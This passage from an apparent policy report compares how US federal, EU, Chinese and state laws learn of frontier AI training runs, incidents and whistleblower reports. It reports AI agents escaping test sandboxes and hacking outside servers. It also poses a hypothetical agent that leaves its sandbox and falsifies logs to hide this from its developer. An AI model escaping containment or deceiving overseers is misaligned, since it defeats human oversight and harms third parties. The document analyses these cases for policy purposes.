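The government did collect information once, through a mandatory survey that BIS sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government when they* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. It suggests that officials might be the first outsiders to know when OpenAI began work on GPT-5.

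Later that year BIS described the survey as a pilot, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The draft rule implies that some companies had completed the survey, but BIS appears not to have published their names, their number or anything they reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned of any runs they didn't already know about.

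There may have been little to report. In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and noted that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". McKernon and colleagues also knew of no model that met that threshold.

The draft was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no final rule appears to have followed, so the quarterly reports never began. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok-3, which took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. A rule in force that winter would probably have covered that training run, so the government dropped the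 reporting requirement at about the time companies began to cross the threshold.

Trump withdrew Biden's instruction but could not repeal the Defense Production Act, which is a statute. A later president could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force.

### Voluntary review under the order of June 2026

Trump's own order on frontier models followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic said the model could exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). About a month later, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The center already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024.

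Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to Manila Bulletin's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that he reconsidered after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

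The order tells agencies to develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to decide what result makes it a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, a developer may then ask the government whether its model is covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose trusted partners who will receive it early. Early access is meant to let these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, repair weaknesses before the public has the model. The agencies include the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and they had 60 days for their tasks, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

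In the passage that Burg and Worcester quote, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, though some news reports described them as a period before public release. Officials could therefore see a model somewhat earlier than those reports suggested, but still only after most or all of its training was over. The order offers officials more than Biden's did in one respect, because they can test the model themselves, whereas the BIS rule would have given them the developer's answers to questions.

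The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks praised this clause. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, wanted Congress to make the review compulsory, and Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Burg and Worcester note that it was unclear how the government would respond if it found a serious danger. A developer could presumably release the model anyway, because the order gives officials no power to block a release.

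The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). But the law firm Skadden advised clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight of model development (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

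### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent auditor would also assess them. Both would report to an independent committee of the company's board.

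The accord therefore covers the training run, which the June order does not. But the companies did not promise to tell the government that a run has started or what happened during it. They also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's acknowledgement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Several bills before Congress would go further and let officials stop a run or require a permit for it.

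| | Draft BIS rule, 2024 | Executive order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Mandatory, but never took effect | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What it applies to | Runs above 10^26 operations and large clusters | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Frontier models in training or use |
| When | Up to six months before a run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and after release |
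| Who learns about the model | BIS | Federal agencies | The company's auditors and board |
| Government power to stop a run | None | None | None |

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

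The companies met government officials again in early December to discuss the next steps. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report, they promised to set up the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of 2026. The White House said the independent oversight committee was meant to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance with the accord, which Trump has called morally binding.

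## Notification in the European Union and filing in China

The European Union already requires the kind of notice that the US Commerce Department drafted but never brought into force. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a model has crossed a compute threshold or is going to cross it. China also requires companies to file, but the filings cover algorithms and services offered to the public rather than training runs.

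### The threshold and the two-week deadline

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

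Providers have stricter duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which covers large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. Under Article 51, models with "high-impact capabilities" have this status. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took a total of more than 10^25 FLOP of computation, about half the amount used for GPT-4.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text, gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory notes, explains that the second condition exists because developers allocate compute well in advance and so can know the total before training ends. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main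 pre-training run begins.

Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100 chips, starting on 1 May. It already knows that the model will cross the threshold, so the notification is due by 15 March, almost seven weeks before the run. If it instead decides on 24 April, the deadline is 8 May, one week into a run of about 29 days. Under the American draft, the notification for the April decision would have been due on 15 July, after the run had ended.

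The notification must contain enough information, such as the estimated compute, to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may start or continue training without waiting for a reply.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has submitted a notification for it or when it is below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A provider must wait six months after a designation before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

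Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither a list nor the number of notifications received, so outsiders cannot check whether every developer above the threshold has notified it.

### Counting compute and modified models

The AI Act's threshold applies to total training compute, so developers must add pre-training and reinforcement learning together. The American draft did not specify whether they should. The European Commission (2025) treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model in its guidelines, so the provider cannot restart the count by releasing an update under a new name.

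The guidelines accept an estimate of the total that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent, whichever calculation method it uses. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a business that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the business cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

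Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose parameters anyone can download, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A business would therefore have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, more than half the total for GPT-4, before it became a provider. It would then have all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notification. If it had modified an ordinary general-purpose model instead, it would only have to document its changes.

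This rule spares small companies the paperwork required of frontier developers. It also misses some dangerous changes, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it.

### Duties after notification

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four further duties. The provider must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must protect the model and the equipment it runs on against intruders. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

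The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply. Signatories promise to have a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and to submit a report on the model by the time they put it on the market. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

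| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to the environment, to property, or to people's health or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Act is less clear about which events providers have to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms in its definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The definition, which the firm quotes, requires that an AI system directly or indirectly led to a harm such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that escapes its sandbox without doing damage may therefore fall outside the definition, although an authority overseeing training runs would want to know about it.

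Two incidents at OpenAI tested the duty in 2026. In July the company's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not formally report a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed that incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

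*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The provider is the first to judge whether an incident is serious. If it considers the incident minor, the AI Office may hear of it only through victims, journalists or employees, if at all.

### The whistleblower tool and the Whistleblower Directive

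Employees can report directly to the AI Office through a secure online channel it opened in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, including contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Whistleblowers can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through an inbox.

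The Office aims to tell the whistleblower within three to six months what it has done. It could act sooner, but if its reply took that long, a run like the one in the example would have ended well before it arrived.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a separate complaints tool for the public, which requires people to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A third channel accepts those complaints from companies that build products on another company's model. A member of the public who suspects that a developer has failed to give notice of a training run cannot use either one.

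Anonymity does not protect an employee whose identity the employer can guess, for example because only four people saw a test result. Article 87 of the AI Act therefore applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The Directive forbids employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for reporting a breach. If a whistleblower challenges such treatment in court, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

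The Directive covers employees, part-time workers, contractors and suppliers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true, and they may go to an authority without first telling their employer. It protects them for going to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

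This protection has applied to reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026, so people who used the whistleblower tool in its first eight months had no automatic protection from retaliation. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers in AI, noted that some insiders might already have been protected during that time if what they reported also broke another EU law covered by the Directive.

The Directive takes effect through the national laws of the member states, and artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some states may be late in extending those laws to AI. The laws also offer little to staff in the United States, who can use the tool but will probably have to rely on American law if their employer fires them. Because the Directive protects people who report breaches, an engineer who considers a run dangerous but cannot point to a duty the company has broken is in a weaker position.

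The Code of Practice partly fills this last gap. It lists examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about systemic risks. The non-retaliation example covers risks as well as breaches and has no geographical limit. But the code is voluntary, and the example gives a dismissed employee no clear right to sue.

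### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Officials may also interview a company's staff. The AI Office added 38 people for the work and now has about 125, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

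The AI Office began with requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first ones to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, external testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set, as described, asked for a list of training runs.

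On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This last point is more worrying for a system of incident reports, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed.

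According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions also covered claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company under these rules.

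Any proceedings would have to settle how far the Act applies to development. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product is on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission spokesman disagreed in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

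The Commission has also said that a provider's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who finds no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a company puts something on the market. The two-week rule supports the Commission's reading, because it would make little sense to require notice before training ends if the law did not yet apply. But the rule does not show that the Office may intervene in the run.

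The Commission's strongest powers are over the European market, where it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The provider would lose its European customers, but this would not stop a training run in an American data centre. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and was using another.

Officials have limited means of checking what they receive. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about compute use and test results. Access can also be slow. After US export control orders, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos.

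### China's filing system

China first required filing for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. Since March 2022, companies have had to file any that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting the service, a company must submit its name, the algorithm's type and use, and a self-assessment of risks. If the documents are complete, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, or its provincial office issues a filing number within 30 working days. The public can read a short description of the algorithm but not the risk assessment. In January 2023, new rules extended the filing requirement to software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video.

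The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services added a second procedure in August 2023. The provider of a public chatbot that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment as well as file its algorithm. It applies to the provincial internet office, which reviews the documents, tests the service, and then passes the application to the national regulator for a decision. The procedure is called filing, but it works much like a permit for release because companies wait for the decision before they open the service to everyone. Baidu, for example, released its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after it received approval.

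A technical standard of February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider has to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 98 percent of them acceptable. It also has to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly in the content of answers, including political subversion, discrimination and false information. Under the standard, providers should also watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, but it includes no test for either.

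China's regulator had approved 302 generative services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Companies that build an application on an approved model use a shorter local registration, which 105 applications had completed by the end of 2024. The published lists name each service, its provider and the date of approval, which makes China more open than the EU on this point.

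The lists do not include how much compute was used to train a model or when training began. Several registered apps can use the same model, so the number of entries does not show how many training runs took place. Officials learn more from the filing documents, especially about the sources of the training data, but only when the model is nearly ready for public release.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and used it only to build a successor would not have to file under these rules. The regulator could still learn of the run through its other contacts with the company.

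## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike China's filing rules, California's SB 53 partly covers models that a company keeps for its own use. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers to report certain incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws requires developers to announce a training run or gives officials the power to stop one.

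### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped write the 2023 proposal for a national registry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the principles that the legislature later drew on. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

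The experts called their approach "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explain that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions.

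### Which developers the law covers

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in the EU, developers must count the compute from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, toward the total. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to use that much compute on.

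A second test identifies large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a new company that raised $10 billion and spent it all on chips would not be large until the year after its sales passed $500 million. It would still have to publish basic facts about the models it releases and report incidents, but it could not be fined under SB 53 for hiding an incident, because those fines apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois use the same two tests and also limit their main penalties to large developers.

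When the law was new, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

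### Safety frameworks and internal use

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they look for catastrophic risks and reduce them. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

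- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten subjects, such as the test results the company considers dangerous, the protection of unreleased parameters and the use of outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but a company must follow the framework it has published and can be penalized up to $1 million for each breach. It may change the framework, even to drop a promise, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

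A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Unreleased models don't need a report, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs officials' agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

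The summaries may give officials their first information about an unreleased model. But they cover risks, and the developer need not include when a run started or how much compute it used. A 29-day run, like the one in the earlier example, could begin and end between two summaries.

### Incidents and deadlines

Under SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
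- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The first item is narrow enough that California would not require a report if thieves copied a model's parameters and nobody was hurt. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report such a theft within five days.

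Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written for companies' lawyers, points out that SB 53 does not define "discover". The developer is therefore the first to decide when the 15 days begin.

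Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. Renting 100,000 chips costs $1 million every three to four hours at the prices Infobae assumed.

### Whistleblowers in California

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. Protected disclosures can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to the press.

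The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities create a catastrophic risk that poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the company has violated the law's rules for developers. The danger may come from any general-purpose model, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

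Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can anonymously report such a danger or violation if they believe in good faith that it exists. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. It can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether other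 staff would otherwise be afraid to speak. An appeal does not suspend such an order.

The California Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, 24 days before Newsom signed it, and critics say late amendments narrowed its whistleblower protections. An engineer who maintains the training cluster may be the first to see signs in the logs that a model has escaped, but is not a covered employee unless the job includes handling such risks. SB 53 also does not mention contractors, whom the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers.

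The defence of limiting SB 53's protection to covered employees is that other staff still have California's general whistleblower law. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explain that this law protects every employee based in California who reasonably believes that the employer has broken a law, including SB 53. Because a large developer must obey its own framework, the cluster engineer could report that the company had ignored a promise made there. But the general law does not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule, and SB 53 does so only if the engineer is a covered employee.

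### New York's register of developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's SB 53 but adds a register.

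From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer files it with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The statement must give:

- the company's names and addresses
- its main owners, meaning anyone with at least 5 percent of a private company or 50 percent of a listed one
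- three people whom officials can contact.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other details change. It also pays a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

New York will therefore register companies rather than models or runs. Developers need not include compute, test results or training plans in the statement, although the office may ask for further information and write additional reporting rules. The ban on operating without a statement resembles a permit requirement, but the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than the cost of two hours of chip rental for the example run.

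New York's RAISE Act has a stricter incident-reporting rule than California's. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. This makes it harder to delay the deadline by leaving an internal investigation open. The act contains no whistleblower protections, so staff in New York must rely on general employment law. Connecticut has its own AI whistleblower rules.

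### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It also has an annually renewed register like New York's and the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The register and whistleblower rules start in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

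Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read it on site and take no copies.

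The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, so officials may not see what the developer removed.

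The audit would supply some of the verification that SB 53 lacks, but it covers only part of the law. The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not with the separate section on incident reports. The auditor could still examine how the company handles incidents, because the framework must describe this, but need not check whether the company reported each one. The company also writes the framework it is audited against, so a developer that makes modest promises could pass easily.

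Whistleblowers have less support in Illinois than in California. Illinois adopted California's definition of a covered employee and its anonymous reporting channel, but left out the rules on legal fees, burden of proof and court orders. The act does not list retaliation among the violations that lead to fines, and nobody can sue under it. A dismissed employee would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act.

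| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normal incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
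| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes, with the right to sue | No | Yes, without the right to sue |

### An escape during a training run

Suppose a large developer has staff in all three states working on a model whose training has already used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer is now training it with reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100 chips. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, engineers discover that an agent left its sandbox during a hacking exercise and copied files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $200,000.

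The three states define a critical safety incident almost identically. If the agent found an open network connection and hid nothing, the developer does not have to report the escape to any of them, because nobody died or was injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer.

Suppose the agent also falsified its logs to hide the connection. This could be the fourth kind of incident, though the developer might argue that the exercise was designed to provoke such deception, or that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If those arguments fail and the engineers noticed the false logs at once, the New York and Illinois reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February, and California's is due by 16 February. If the engineers notice the false logs only on 8 February, the New York and Illinois deadlines move to 11 February, and California's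 is either 16 or 23 February, depending on what "discover" means. If the agent had put lives at risk, for example by disabling hospital equipment, all three states would require a warning within 24 hours.

The developer can keep training in the meantime. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster performs about 10^25 FLOP in 72 hours and 5.2 × 10^25 in 15 days. By California's deadline, the run could therefore have used more than twice as much additional compute as GPT-4's entire training.

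The laws may not require a report if the agent escapes earlier in the run. They require reports about frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the agent escaped after 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer could argue that its model was not yet a frontier model. However, the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train such a model, which suggests otherwise. No court appears to have decided the point.

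Officials might still learn of an escape that the developer does not have to report. The developer might assess it as a risk of internal use and include it in the next summary, but the laws do not define internal use, so the developer could argue that training does not count. A covered employee could report the escape to the attorney general in California or Illinois if it pointed to a catastrophic risk or a violation. The victim could also report it, since all three states accept reports from the public, but none of the laws requires the developer to tell the victim.

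The example resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Incident reports filed with California are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public cannot look up whether OpenAI filed one.

### The first year of SB 53

Before the law took effect, only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents, according to a Stanford University group cited by CalMatters (2025). The average transparency score the group gave the industry had also fallen over the previous year. Early in 2026, Mondaq reported that the state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime.

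No official count of company filings exists yet. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on incidents, and the state's attorney general must produce annual reports on whistleblower complaints. Both sets of reports will contain only anonymous, combined figures. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Outsiders can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, but they cannot see the internal-use summaries or check whether a company reported every incident.

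California's attorney general appears not to have announced any fine under SB 53 by early December 2026. This could be because companies complied or because officials had no way to detect violations.

Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, see the law as a critical first step. They say some basic questions remain open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also conclude that California must get enough information on serious incidents, become better at evaluating models, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Several contributors have since joined organisations that the law affects. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another, Cuéllar, works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the study, has joined OpenAI.

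California has already begun to add to the law. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must register with the state from 2029, and those that meet higher standards can apply for an official credential. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. An executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies. It also discussed a "kill switch" that the government would verify. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

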